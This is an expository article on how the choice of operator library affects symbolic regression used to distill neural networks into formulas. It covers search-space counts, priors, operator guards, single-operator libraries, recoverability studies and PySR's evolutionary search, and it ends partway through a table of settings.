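# Operator libraries in symbolic regression for distilling neural networks

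## What symbolic distillation does and where the operator library enters

Symbolic distillation replaces a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short mathematical formula. A neural network computes its outputs using thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. A reader can rarely tell from the weights what function the network computes. With a formula like $kq_1q_2/r^2$, the reader can see that the result falls with the square of $r$ and can compare the formula with one in a textbook.

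Symbolic regression is the technique that finds the formula. Ordinary regression starts with a formula of fixed form, such as a straight line, and fits its constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form and the constants together. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) make this distinction central to their account of the method in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. Makke and Chawla (2022), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, illustrate it with a table of measurements on pairs of charged particles: the two charges, the distance between them and the force. A weighted sum of the charges and the distance would be readable but probably wrong. A neural network would predict the force well without explaining it. An ideal symbolic regression would return $kq_1q_2/r^2$, which requires finding both the form of the expression and the value of $k$, about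 $9 \times 10^9$.

Symbolic distillation is symbolic regression on a table of the inputs and outputs of a trained network or one of its components. A component is any part of a network, such as a layer, that maps inputs to outputs and can be studied alone. As in any symbolic regression, the search builds its formulas from an operator library, which is the list of operations and functions, such as addition, multiplication, sine and exponential, that a formula may contain.

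### One component, step by step

Suppose a component with five inputs, $x_0$ to $x_4$, and one output has learned to compute $2.5382\cos(x_3) + x_0^2 - 0.5$, but nobody knows this yet. The formula comes from the demonstration in the documentation of PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program. The demonstration generates its 100 data points directly from the formula, and here they stand in for a component's recorded inputs and outputs.

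The first step is to record the chosen component's inputs and outputs while sample data runs through the whole network. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes a software package that does this by wrapping the component, for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. If the component has several outputs, each gets a separate search.

Next, the user chooses a library. The demonstration allows addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponential and reciprocal, along with variables and numerical constants. Makke and Chawla define the space of candidate formulas as all compositions of library functions. For example, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and the constants $+1$ and $-1$, one can make every polynomial in $x$ with whole-number coefficients, but not $\sin x$ or even $x/2$.

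"Library" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. In SINDy, a method for finding the equations of systems that change over time, the library is a list of finished terms, and the answer must be a weighted sum of them. Tan and colleagues describe PySR as library-free, which is true only in this sense, because the user still decides which operators may appear.

The search itself works on expression trees. A tree has operators at its branching points and variables or constants at its ends. The formula $x_0^2 + \cos(x_3)$ looks like this:

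```
         +
        / \
       ×   cos
      / \    \
    x0   x0   x3
```

The search alters such trees, tunes their constants and keeps the ones that fit. By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting nodes, so this tree has a complexity of 6. Three of those nodes are for squaring $x_0$, which has to be written as $x_0$ times $x_0$ because the library has no squaring operator. Users can also weight nodes differently. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, argues that the simplest expression is whichever one its user finds easiest to interpret, noting that a dilogarithm is common in particle physics but very odd in fluid dynamics. In SymTorch, a sine or an exponential has a default complexity of 3.

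What comes back is a list of formulas. For the demonstration it runs as follows, with constants rounded:

| Complexity | Formula | Loss (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.432$ | 42.354 |
| 3 | $x_0^2$ | 3.437 |
| 5 | $x_0^2 - 0.281$ | 3.358 |
| 6 | $x_0^2 + \cos(x_3)$ | 1.368 |
| 8 | $x_0^2 + 2.457\cos(x_3)$ | 0.246 |
| 10 | $x_0^2 + 2.538(\cos(x_3) - 0.197)$ | 0.000 |

This list is a Pareto front, meaning that for each formula on it, the search found no other that was both simpler and more accurate. The last row is the target written in a different form, since $2.538 \times 0.197$ is 0.5. If the library had lacked cosine, the search could still have found $\sin(x_3 + 1.571)$, which uses two more nodes. If the library had also lacked sine, no formula of any length would have equaled the target.

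Someone, or some rule, then has to pick. PySR can score each formula by how much it improves on the one before it, per unit of added complexity:

$$\text{score}_i = -\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_i/\text{loss}_{i-1})}{\text{complexity}_i - \text{complexity}_{i-1}}$$

The step from 1 to 3 scores 1.26, the step from 3 to 5 only 0.01, and the last step scores infinity because the loss drops to zero. The loss seldom reaches zero for real components, and other selection rules are in use. *PRISM-UDE* (2026), a study of transistor models, takes the simplest formula whose loss lies within a fixed tolerance of the best. The formula with the best fit may also perform worse in its intended use. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), a formula of complexity 30 best matched the rates of change that the search was fitting, yet one of complexity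 23 did better when the researchers simulated whole trajectories.

The last, optional step is to replace the network component with the formula. In SymTorch, the rest of the network can then keep training to compensate for some of the error this introduces. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, refitted the constants to the original data for a similar reason, since each round of fitting adds error. Speed is sometimes the only motive, as in the transistor study, which distils a neural correction term so that a circuit simulator doesn't have to evaluate a multi-layer network at every time step.

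### Law, network and formula

Symbolic distillation involves three functions: the data-generating law, which produced the training data; the function the network computes, which may differ from that law; and the formula the search returns. Training brings the network closer to the law, at least on the training data, and symbolic regression brings the formula closer to the network. Neither step compares the formula with the law, so a low loss on the Pareto front is evidence that the formula matches the network, and only indirect evidence that it matches the law.

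A formula can therefore match the network without recovering the underlying law. Tan and colleagues found a mild case of this in networks they trained on particles that attract or repel one another. They expected one component to compute the force between two particles, but the formulas for two of the force laws lacked the mass of the particle being acted on. The component had learned accelerations, which are forces divided by that mass. The complete network predicted the motion equally well whether the component computed forces or accelerations.

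In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a more drastic case. They trained a network of 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force, and ran PySR on those outputs with a library of addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponential and reciprocal. Newton's law, $Gm_1m_2/r^2$, needs about ten nodes with these operators, and the search allowed up to 20. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$, which does not include distance.

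On its own, that result could mean a bad library or a weak search. Vafa and colleagues ruled out both by running the same search on the outputs of a control, a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions. The search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the fault lay with the network's force function. The network wasn't necessarily computing nested cosines, though. A search always returns some formula, and a strange short one may be only a poor summary of an irregular function.

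The opposite mismatch also occurs. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and distilled its answers. The correct rule, $x_0 + x_1$, was on the Pareto front, but the scoring rule ranked a longer expression with reciprocals and a sine higher. The researchers take this to mean that the model adds mostly correctly but makes systematic errors. Choosing $x_0 + x_1$ would therefore give the correct rule for addition but a slightly inaccurate description of the model. The particular reciprocals may mean little, but they were fitted to errors that the model does make.

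Which mismatch matters depends on what the formula is for. Cranmer and colleagues distilled a formula for the density of dark matter from a network. On data outside the training range, the formula's average error was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network. The formula described the network poorly on those data, but an astronomer would still want it because its predictions were more accurate.

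### Why not fit the raw data?

If the law is the goal, training a network first looks like a detour. The main argument for it concerns the size of the search. Cranmer and colleagues imagine a quantity $z$ that depends on 100 time steps, with five measurements at each:

$$z = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(\mathbf{x}_j)\Big), \qquad g(\mathbf{x}_j) = \exp(x_{j,3}) + \cos(2x_{j,1}), \qquad f(y) = y^2$$

Suppose finding $f$ alone would mean searching $N$ candidate formulas, and finding $g$ alone another $N$. The raw data has columns for $z$ and the measurements but none for the values of $g$, so a guess at $g$ can only be tested together with a guess at $f$. That makes $N^2$ pairs to search.

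We can now train a network of the same shape, with one sub-network in place of $g$, a sum, and another sub-network in place of $f$. After training, we can record the inputs and outputs of both sub-networks. These records supply the missing column, at least approximately, so the search can fit $g$ and $f$ separately, with $2N$ candidates in all. If $N$ is a billion, that is two billion candidates instead of the $10^{18}$ in the joint search.

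The count is more a guide to difficulty than a forecast of running time, because practical searches never go through every candidate. It also assumes that the network learns each function in a single component. Tan and colleagues warn that an unconstrained network may split one function across several components, leaving no single component with a short formula to find. Even with one component per function, doubling $g$ and having $f$ halve its input leaves the predictions unchanged, so the two formulas may contain constants that cancel only when the formulas are combined.

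Two further reasons have to do with the data. The first is that a network fitted to noisy measurements can smooth out the noise, although it can also smooth out a real kink. *Neural Symbollic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modelling* (2026) proposes using the network only for smoothing and extracting the equation in a separate regression step, and argues that this makes the equation more stable under noise. The second reason is that a network gives an output for any input, measured or not. Tan and colleagues trained networks on ten data points each, with a penalty for violating a known differential equation, and then sampled each network at 5,000 points for the symbolic search. The sampled points reflect only the differential equation, the ten original points and any errors the network made between those points.

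### Origins and the three families

Programs that look for formulas in data go back to the 1970s, when Patrick Langley's BACON rediscovered versions of Coulomb's law and other textbook results. In 2009, Schmidt and Lipson applied the idea to noisy laboratory measurements, without using a neural network. They filmed air-track oscillators and swinging pendulums, gave an evolutionary search the algebraic operators and functions such as sine and cosine, and obtained energy laws and equations of motion. They reported a Pareto front instead of a single answer, and noticed that it tends to have a cliff, a complexity at which accuracy jumps. In all their experiments, the formula at the cliff was an exact physical law. Their work led to a commercial program, Eureqa.

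Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, built the operator library into a neural network. The units of their equation learner compute sines, cosines, sigmoids (S-shaped curves) or products of two inputs, or pass a value on unchanged. A penalty during training drives most of the weights to zero, and the remaining connections define a formula. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) calls this probably the first work of its kind. Martius and Lampert left out square roots and logarithms because they accept only positive inputs, so their network could not represent a formula with a logarithm. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) added division in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*.

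Cranmer and colleagues combined the two lines of research in 2020. They trained an otherwise ordinary network whose structure matched the physics, then ran Eureqa on each component separately, using a library of arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons and an if-then operator. They presented this as a way to extend any existing symbolic regression program, not just Eureqa, to problems with many variables.

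Three families of methods now do this. Evolutionary search, as in PySR, evolves expression trees built from the library's operators and scores each complete formula against the recorded outputs. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns a one-variable curve for every connection, and its software then replaces each curve with whichever function from a list fits best after scaling and shifting. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, trains a network on the data, uses it to test for properties such as symmetry that allow the problem to be split into smaller ones, and tries short formulas on the pieces.

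## How the choice of operators sets the search space

An operator library works like the grammar of a small language. Variables and constants, the leaves of an expression tree, are complete formulas on their own. A unary operator such as sine turns one formula into a longer one, and a binary operator such as addition joins two. With $S$ for any formula, $u$ for any unary operator and $b$ for any binary operator, the grammar is:

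$$S \to \text{leaf} \;\mid\; u(S) \;\mid\; b(S, S)$$

Applying these rules repeatedly produces every formula the search could return. So the library determines, before the search starts, how many formulas of each size exist and which functions can be written as short formulas.

### Counting the formulas

Let $T(n)$ be the number of expression trees with exactly $n$ nodes, for a library with $L$ leaves, $U$ unary operators and $B$ binary operators. Then

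$$T(1) = L, \qquad T(n) = U\,T(n-1) + B\sum_{i=1}^{n-2} T(i)\,T(n-1-i)$$

The term with $U$ counts the trees that have a unary operator at the top, which leaves $n-1$ nodes for the tree below it. The sum counts the trees with a binary operator at the top, whose two branches share the other $n-1$ nodes in every possible way.

Suppose the leaves are $x$ and a fitted constant $c$, and the binary operators are addition and multiplication, so that $L = 2$ and $B = 2$. With no unary operator, $T(3) = 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ and $T(5) = 2(2 \times 8 + 8 \times 2) = 64$. Adding unary operators has this effect:

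| Nodes | No unary operator | One (sine) | Three (sine, exponential, logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 64 | 114 | 658 |
| 7 | 640 | 1,722 | 20,458 |
| 9 | 7,168 | 29,794 | 707,746 |

Three extra functions multiply the number of five-node trees by about 10, and the number of nine-node trees by almost 100.

Many of these trees are algebraically equal. Among the eight three-node trees with no unary operator, $c + x$ repeats $x + c$, and $c \times x$ repeats $x \times c$. $c + c$ and $c \times c$ are only constants, and $x + x$ is a special case of $cx$. That leaves three new forms, $x + c$, $cx$ and $x^2$. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) did this sorting on a large scale. Their program generates every formula up to a size limit instead of sampling. With one variable, fitted constants, a reciprocal and five binary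 operators, they found 5.2 million valid trees of up to ten nodes but only 134,234 distinct functions. Even the smaller number is probably too high. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026), which reuses the program's function generator, notes that many duplicates remain because the algebra software fails to simplify them.

In an exhaustive search, a larger operator library limits the user to shorter formulas. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that more operators mean more functions at each complexity, which lowers the maximum complexity the computer can search.

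### What a library makes simple

A library also favors some functions over others when it can express all of them. Take $\tanh x$, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If the library includes tanh, the formula has two nodes. If it has only arithmetic and the exponential, the same function becomes

$$\tanh x = 1 - \frac{2}{e^{2x} + 1}$$

which has ten. Now consider a rival, $x/(1 + cx^2)$, which has nine nodes in either library. Near zero, with $c = 1/3$, the two curves almost coincide. If the recorded inputs all lie there, a search that prefers simpler formulas will return tanh with the first library and may well return the rival with the second. Further out the two part ways, since tanh levels off while the rival sinks back toward zero.

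Redundant operators can be worth including. Bartlett and colleagues kept a reciprocal, although a power with a fitted exponent can do the same job, because it lowers the complexity of every function that uses it, so more varied functions fit under the size limit. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), a search for formulas in cosmology, treats the choice of operators as a prior, meaning a judgment, made before looking at the data, about which formulas are likely. It recommends trying several libraries and comparing their Pareto fronts, because a formula that appears on all of them depends less on the choice of library.

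### Weights, nesting limits and guards

Users can also state their preferences explicitly, for example by assigning weights to operators, as in PySR. These weights mostly change the ranking of candidates, but they also exclude some formulas if the size limit applies to the weighted total. With a limit of 20, an operator of weight 10 can appear only once, because two of them and a leaf of weight 1 add up to 21.

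Where should the weights come from? One answer is to count operators in formulas that scientists have already written. The best-known example is the Bayesian machine scientist, a program by Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues, which uses operator frequencies from named equations on Wikipedia. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) explains how the frequencies become a prior. For each operator $o$, the prior has to reproduce the average number of uses per equation in the collection, and also the average of the square of that number. Among all the distributions that do this, the method takes the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. It has the form

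$$p(m) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_o \big(\alpha_o n_o + \beta_o n_o^2\big)\Big)$$

where $n_o$ is the number of times formula $m$ uses operator $o$, and the numbers $\alpha_o$ and $\beta_o$ are set to match the collection. This amounts to a complexity penalty with a separate price for each operator. Before any data arrive, the most probable formula is a bare constant, with no operators at all. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, present the probabilistic approach as an alternative to the rules of thumb that most programs use to balance fit against complexity.

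Operator weights taken from existing formulas depend on which formulas are counted. *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (2024) found that operator frequencies fall off exponentially from the most common operator to the rarest, and suggested penalizing formulas that stray far from this pattern. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took its frequencies from a catalog of models of cosmic inflation. In that catalog, multiplication has a frequency of 0.177, division 0.133, addition 0.045 and the exponential 0.021, so a multiplication is about eight times as probable as an exponential. These frequencies may suit cosmology, but there is no obvious reason they should suit chemistry. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) dropped the Wikipedia prior for a similar reason, replacing it with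 a plain penalty per operator and checks on whether a formula obeys the constraints of thermodynamics. Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, instead learn the operator weights from the data. Their method models the output as a weighted sum of several trees, each with its own operator weights.

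In symbolic distillation, a prior based on published formulas is easier to justify when the goal is to recover the law that generated the data than when it is to describe what a trained component computes. The component may compute a function that no scientist would write down, and the prior would then steer the search away from an accurate description of it.

Nesting limits are blunter because they forbid certain operators inside others, however well the resulting formula fits. A ban on cosines inside cosines would have excluded the $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$ that Vafa and colleagues got from a network trained to predict orbits. In the example with three unary operators, forbidding any unary operator inside another cuts the number of five-node trees from 658 to 136. But nesting limits can also exclude a correct formula. The formula for a frequency-modulated radio signal, for example, has a sine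 inside a sine, as in $\sin(x + \sin y)$. Banning only sines inside sines achieves little if the library has a cosine, because $\sin(x + \cos(y - 1.571))$ is the same function to three decimal places.

Some methods make unusual combinations of operators improbable without ruling them out. *Priors for symbolic regression* (2023) does this with a simple language model trained on the sequences of operators in 161 scientific equations. *Parsing the Language of Expression* (2025) estimates an operator's probability from the operator above it in the expression tree, its neighbors and its level.

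Some operators accept only some inputs. If a candidate formula takes the logarithm of a negative number at even one recorded point, its loss is undefined there, and the search would normally have to discard the formula. Leaving such operators out, as Martius and Lampert did, avoids the problem. The alternative is to guard the operator by changing it to handle those inputs. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses $\log(|v| + a)$ and $\sqrt{|v|}$, where $v$ is a variable and $a$ is a fitted constant. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) has operators return a safe value, such as 1 or 0, wherever the true result is undefined.

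A guard keeps more candidate formulas valid, but it slightly changes the functions being searched. For example, $\log|x|$ equals $\log x$ for positive inputs and mirrors those values for negative inputs, where $\log x$ has no real value. In $\log(|v| + a)$, a positive $a$ stops the function from going to minus infinity at zero. Default values can create jumps. For example, a guarded $1/x$ that returns 1 at zero has enormous values just on either side of zero. Readers of a formula with guards should check whether the recorded inputs ever trigger them.

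### Representable and reachable

A function is representable if some formula built from the library, within the size limit, equals it exactly. It is reachable if the search also finds that formula within its computing budget. Yao and colleagues use "library reachability" similarly, for targets that a search can recover with a stated vocabulary and budget, without knowing what the variables mean. Unlike representability, reachability also depends on the search method, the data and often luck, so it is better measured as a success rate over many runs.

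Roy and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the probabilities in their method concentrate around the true function if the library can express it, and around the best available approximation if it can't. The proof doesn't cover search time, so a program sampling formulas one at a time could still take very long to find that function or approximation.

The gap between the two properties is widest for a library with just one operator. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that

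$$\text{eml}(x, y) = e^x - \ln y$$

together with the constant 1, generates everything on a scientific calculator: arithmetic, powers, roots, logarithms, trigonometric functions, and constants such as $\pi$. The exponential is immediate, since $\text{eml}(x, 1) = e^x - \ln 1 = e^x$. The logarithm takes three applications:

$$\text{eml}(1, x) = e - \ln x$$
$$\text{eml}(e - \ln x,\; 1) = e^{e - \ln x} = e^e/x$$
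$$\text{eml}(1,\; e^e/x) = e - (e - \ln x) = \ln x$$

Odrzywołek found the operator by computer search, testing candidates until one could rebuild a list of 36 standard constants, functions and operations.

This library can express every calculator function if the size limit is large enough, but its node counts don't match the usual sense of simplicity. The double exponential $e^{e^x}$ takes five nodes, while subtraction takes 11, multiplication 17 and addition 19, so a search that penalized nodes would try $e^{e^x}$ long before $x + y$.

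Because every branching point holds the same operator, a formula becomes a tree of identical units, and ordinary neural-network training can find it. Each input of each unit starts as a blend of the constant 1, a variable and the output of the unit below. Training adjusts the blend and then pushes it toward a single choice, which leaves a readable formula. Starting from random blends, Odrzywołek recovered the exact formula in every run for trees two operators deep, in about a quarter of runs at depths 3 and 4, in less than 1% at depth 5, and in none of 448 attempts at depth 6. The formula Odrzywołek's search found for multiplication has depth 8.

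The search space contains the correct formulas, but training from a random start fails to get close enough to them. When Odrzywołek started from the correct tree and added random noise to its weights, training returned to the exact answer every time, even at depths 5 and 6.

Later work has turned up relatives of eml. Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, lists several, including $e^x/\ln y$, $\ln x/e^y$ and $(\ln x)^{1/y}$, each paired with a particular constant. There are also operators with three inputs that need no constant, such as

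$$T(x, y, z) = \frac{e^x}{e^y} \cdot \frac{\ln x}{\ln z}$$

which equals 1 whenever its inputs are equal. A scheme by Stachowiak covers the two-input operators: take a function and its inverse, here the exponential and the logarithm, apply one to each input, and combine the results with an operation such as subtraction or division. There is still no general theory of which combinations work.

In the same paper, "all elementary functions" means finite formulas made from calculator functions. This leaves out the roots of general fifth-degree polynomials, which some branches of mathematics also count as elementary. Sine and cosine need complex numbers in the intermediate steps because real exponentials, logarithms and arithmetic can't produce a function that oscillates forever, as G. H. Hardy proved.

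Odrzywołek hopes that one of the variants will be easier to train, and sketches a network that would use $F(z) = e^z + \ln z$ as its only nonlinear function. If the layers can also divide, the network can recover the exponential exactly. Subtracting $F(z)$ and $\ln 2$ from $F(2z)$ cancels the logarithms and leaves $e^{2z} - e^z$. Similarly, subtracting $F(z)$ and $\ln 3$ from $F(3z)$ leaves $e^{3z} - e^z$. Dividing the second result by the first gives $e^z + 1$. Subtracting 1 leaves the exponential, and subtracting the exponential from $F(z)$ gives the logarithm. Whether such a network can be trained efficiently is an open question. So far, this work has produced more libraries that can represent everything on the calculator, but it has not made the formulas easier to find.

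### When the larger set of formulas does worse

Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, found clear cases where a method that can represent more formulas recovers fewer of them. They trained eml trees of depth 3 with the same operator and leaves, changing only where the variables $x$ and $y$ could enter the tree. In the bottom-only architecture, both variables can enter only at the bottom. The $x$-everywhere architecture also lets $x$ enter at every other level, so it can represent every formula the bottom-only architecture can, and more. A third architecture lets both variables enter at the bottom and at the top.

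Gupta and LaGrow trained on 441 noiseless points, then snapped each blend to a single choice. They counted a run as a success only if the resulting formula matched the target almost to machine precision on the training points and also fitted new points from a wider range. They ran the $x$-everywhere architecture 64 times on each main target and the bottom-only one 256 times. They write their targets as nested eml expressions, which simplify to the formulas below. The last row is a normalized form of a standard equation for the current through a diode, which they ran 32 times per architecture.

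| Target | $x$ everywhere (larger set) | Bottom only (smaller set) |
|---|---|---|
| $e - e^x + \ln y$ | 0% | 99.6% |
| $e^e/(e^y - \ln x)$ | 100% | 16.8% |
| $e^x - 1$ | 18 of 32 runs | 0 of 32 runs (not representable) |

Representability can't explain the difference in the first row, since both architectures contain the formula. In the last row, the smaller set doesn't contain the formula, because at this depth the bottom-only tree can't pass a plain $x$ to the top operator. When the top operator joined two equally deep branches, no architecture recovered the target in any of 3,776 runs, although all three could represent these targets.

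The slopes of eml may be part of the explanation. The slope is $e^a$ with respect to the left input $a$ and $-1/b$ with respect to the right input $b$. Training adjusts weights in proportion to these slopes, so for inputs above 1, corrections grow when they pass through left inputs and shrink when they pass through right ones. In the $x$-everywhere architecture, the training signal for $x$ was 1.58 times the signal for $y$ on the target it never recovered, and 0.67 times on the target it always recovered. But the bottom-only architecture had a ratio of 2.3 on the target it recovered 99.6% of the time, so the ratio can't fully explain recovery. Gupta and LaGrow call it a correlate and leave the cause open.

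A weakness of the comparison is that the two architectures started from different kinds of random weights, each following its own established procedure. When the researchers gave the bottom-only architecture the other's starting weights, on a target built from a different operator, its success rate fell from 84.4% to zero. The study therefore shows that a larger set of formulas doesn't guarantee better recovery, but it doesn't prove that the routing of variables alone made the difference. Its suggestion to train several architectures and keep the formula with the lowest error on held-out data holds up either way. For the diode equation, this recovered the target in 28 of 32 runs, more than any single architecture did.

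### Adding and removing operators that the target can do without

Gupta and LaGrow did not vary the operators. Isolating the library's effect would require enlarging or shrinking it while keeping the target representable, and few studies do this without changing anything else.

Yao and colleagues tested something close to enlarging the operator library, using 129 synthetic problems from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. Their search starts from a list of ready-made terms, built mechanically from arithmetic, powers, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, and adds them one at a time, up to a limit of five. It solved 77.7% of the problems, where a problem counts as solved if the result predicts more than 95% of test points to within 1%. When they added terms proposed by a language model to the list, the rate was 77.3% if the model knew what the variables stood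 for and 77.7% if it didn't. The extra terms did help when the original list held only polynomials, which alone solved 27.5%, because they supplied functions that the list lacked.

Enlarging the list also made the search miss some solutions it had found before. The search picks the most helpful term at each step and never goes back, so a new term that looks good early on can lead it away from a combination it would otherwise have found. Libraries for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks may have a similar problem. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes its list of 25 functions as making it substantially harder to choose the right function for each curve.

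An experiment on a distilled network comes from Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*. They trained a network on the accelerations of three particles that obey the Axilrod-Teller law, an energy that depends on all three at once and isn't a sum over pairs:

$$V = \frac{\nu\,(1 + 3\cos A\cos B\cos C)}{(abc)^3}$$

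Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides of the triangle that the particles form, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are its angles, and $\nu$ sets the strength. PySR recovered this law from the network's learned energy function, apart from an irrelevant constant and a tiny extra term. But the library included a cube and a reciprocal, which may have been chosen with this law in mind, since it has a cube in the denominator.

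One further search left out the cube operator, and another left out all the unary operators. The target can still be expressed without them, but it takes more nodes. With a cube operator, $(abc)^3$ takes 6 nodes. With only a square it takes 12, and with multiplication alone 17. Both searches still found the same numerator and the same dependence on distance, although the agreement with the true law fell from an $R^2$ of about 0.98 to 0.95. Adding a sine and an exponential as distractors did no harm either, but that test used only values computed from the exact law, which are cleaner than a network's outputs. On a less thoroughly trained network, the search without the cube succeeded with one of two random seeds, while the search with no unary operators succeeded with both. Two seeds are too few to tell whether the cube mattered there.

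Changing the leaves had a much larger effect. Kalabalık and colleagues had given the search the three distances and the cosines of the angles. The cosines add no information, since the sides of a triangle determine its angles. But with only the distances, the search stalled at an $R^2$ of about 0.4 and recovered none of the angular term. Writing the three cosines in terms of the sides takes dozens of nodes, so the law had become either too long for the size limit or too hard to find.

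## How PySR searches for a formula that matches a component

A library with three unary operators allows more than 700,000 trees of nine nodes, even with only one variable and one constant at the ends. PySR's default size limit is 30 nodes, which allows far too many trees to try one by one. The program therefore keeps a stock of candidate formulas and improves them by a process modeled on evolution. It copies good formulas, makes small random changes to the copies and lets the results compete.

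### One round of evolution

PySR starts with random formulas in separate populations, so that one can build on a polynomial while another builds on a sine. PySR's *API Reference* lists the current defaults as 31 populations of 27 formulas each.

Within a population, the program repeatedly holds a tournament. It draws 15 formulas at random and ranks them by fitness. The fittest wins with probability 0.982, and if it loses, the next one gets the same chance, and so on down the ranking. Tan and colleagues describe tournaments of two, which favor the fittest formulas much less strongly because the best of 27 formulas would take part in only 7% of them, compared with 56% of tournaments of 15.

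A candidate formula's fitness depends on its loss and complexity. PySR can add a fixed penalty per unit of complexity, but this penalty is zero by default. Instead, the program counts how many recent candidates have each complexity and penalizes candidates whose complexity is common, which stops long formulas from displacing short ones.

The program then copies the winner and usually mutates the copy. The default weights work out to these shares:

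| Mutation | Share | Needs an operator from the library? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate part of the tree | 50% | No |
| Add a node at an end or the top | 29% | Yes |
| Delete a node | 10% | No |
| Exchange an operator for another | 3.4% | Yes |
| Change nothing | 3.2% | No |
| Swap an operator's two inputs | 2.3% | No |
| Exchange a variable for another | 1.2% | No |
| Everything else | 0.6% | Sometimes |

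A rotation changes which operator is at the top of the expression tree, so that $x + (y \times z)$ becomes $(x + y) \times z$. About 2.6% of the time, the program instead performs a crossover, in which two formulas exchange branches. It may reject a change, depending on the fitness of the result. If it accepts, the new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, so a good formula survives only as long as its copies keep being selected.

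PySR draws from the operator library when it generates the initial formulas and in about a third of the mutations. Rotations, deletions and crossovers only reuse operators that are already in the population. Including operators that the final formula doesn't use can slow the search. If PySR picks each operator with equal probability, doubling the library from five operators to ten halves the chance of drawing the one a formula needs and makes three correct draws in a row one-eighth as likely.

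After roughly a thousand mutations per population, PySR simplifies the formulas, for example by merging $x + x + x$ into $3x$, although it applies only a few such rules. It also fits the constants in about one formula in seven, using a standard gradient-based method to reduce the loss. Without this fitting, a formula with the right form would often score worse than one with the wrong form. For example, a sine with the wrong frequency can fit worse than a constant, so the search might drop the sine before finding the right frequency.

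Throughout the search, PySR records the best formula found so far at each complexity, and the Pareto front comes from this record. In the migration step at the end of each iteration, copies from the record replace an average of 1.7 of a population's 27 formulas, while formulas from other populations replace only about 0.01. The populations therefore influence one another almost entirely through the record.

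A component's recorded inputs and outputs often fill thousands of rows. When a table has more than 1,000 rows, PySR by default compares candidates on small random batches (256 rows for a table of 5,000) and uses the full table only to decide which candidates enter the record.

A default run has 100 iterations and makes a few million mutations, but the search has no natural stopping point. In *Tuning and Workflow Tips*, PySR's author describes letting final runs go on for a week, because a search can appear to settle and then find a new family of formulas. Separate runs can also produce different formulas. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, ran PySR for 400 iterations on results from a simulation of colliding atomic nuclei. On one dataset, the $R^2$ of PySR's formulas ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across five runs, while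 neural networks trained on the same data averaged 0.97 and hardly varied. A poor formula from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the operator library lacks something.

### Setting the library and its limits

PySR's default library is addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with no unary operators. With these defaults, PySR can only produce ratios of polynomials, which exclude even functions as common as sine. PySR's *Operators* lists several dozen other ready-made operators, including roots, logarithms, hyperbolic functions, the gamma function, comparisons and rounding.

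Users can also define an operator in a line of code, such as `inv(x) = 1/x`. The operator must accept any input without crashing, and should return NaN ("not a number") where the function has no value. A single NaN gives the whole formula an infinite loss, so the search avoids formulas that are invalid anywhere in the data. If PySR scores formulas on batches of the data, an invalid formula can survive until PySR checks it on the full table. To export formulas that use the operator, the user must also define it in SymPy, the algebra package that PySR uses to process its results.

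PySR's documentation shows how unusual a custom operator can be with a search for $y = p_{3x+1} - 5$, where $p_i$ is the $i$th prime number. The operator rounds its input to a whole number $i$ and returns the $i$th prime, or NaN if the input is outside the range from 0.5 to 1,000.

Four settings limit how the search may use its operators. PySR's *Features and Options* explains most of them.

| Setting | Example | Effect |
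|---|---|---|
| `complexity_of_operators` | Sine costs 2 | Each sine counts as two nodes |
| `constraints` | Exponents have a complexity of at most 1 | Allows $(x_0+3)^{5.5}$ but not $5.5^{x_0+3}$ |
| `nested_constraints` | No cosine inside a sine | Excludes $\sin(\cos x)$ and $\sin(1 + \cos x)$ |
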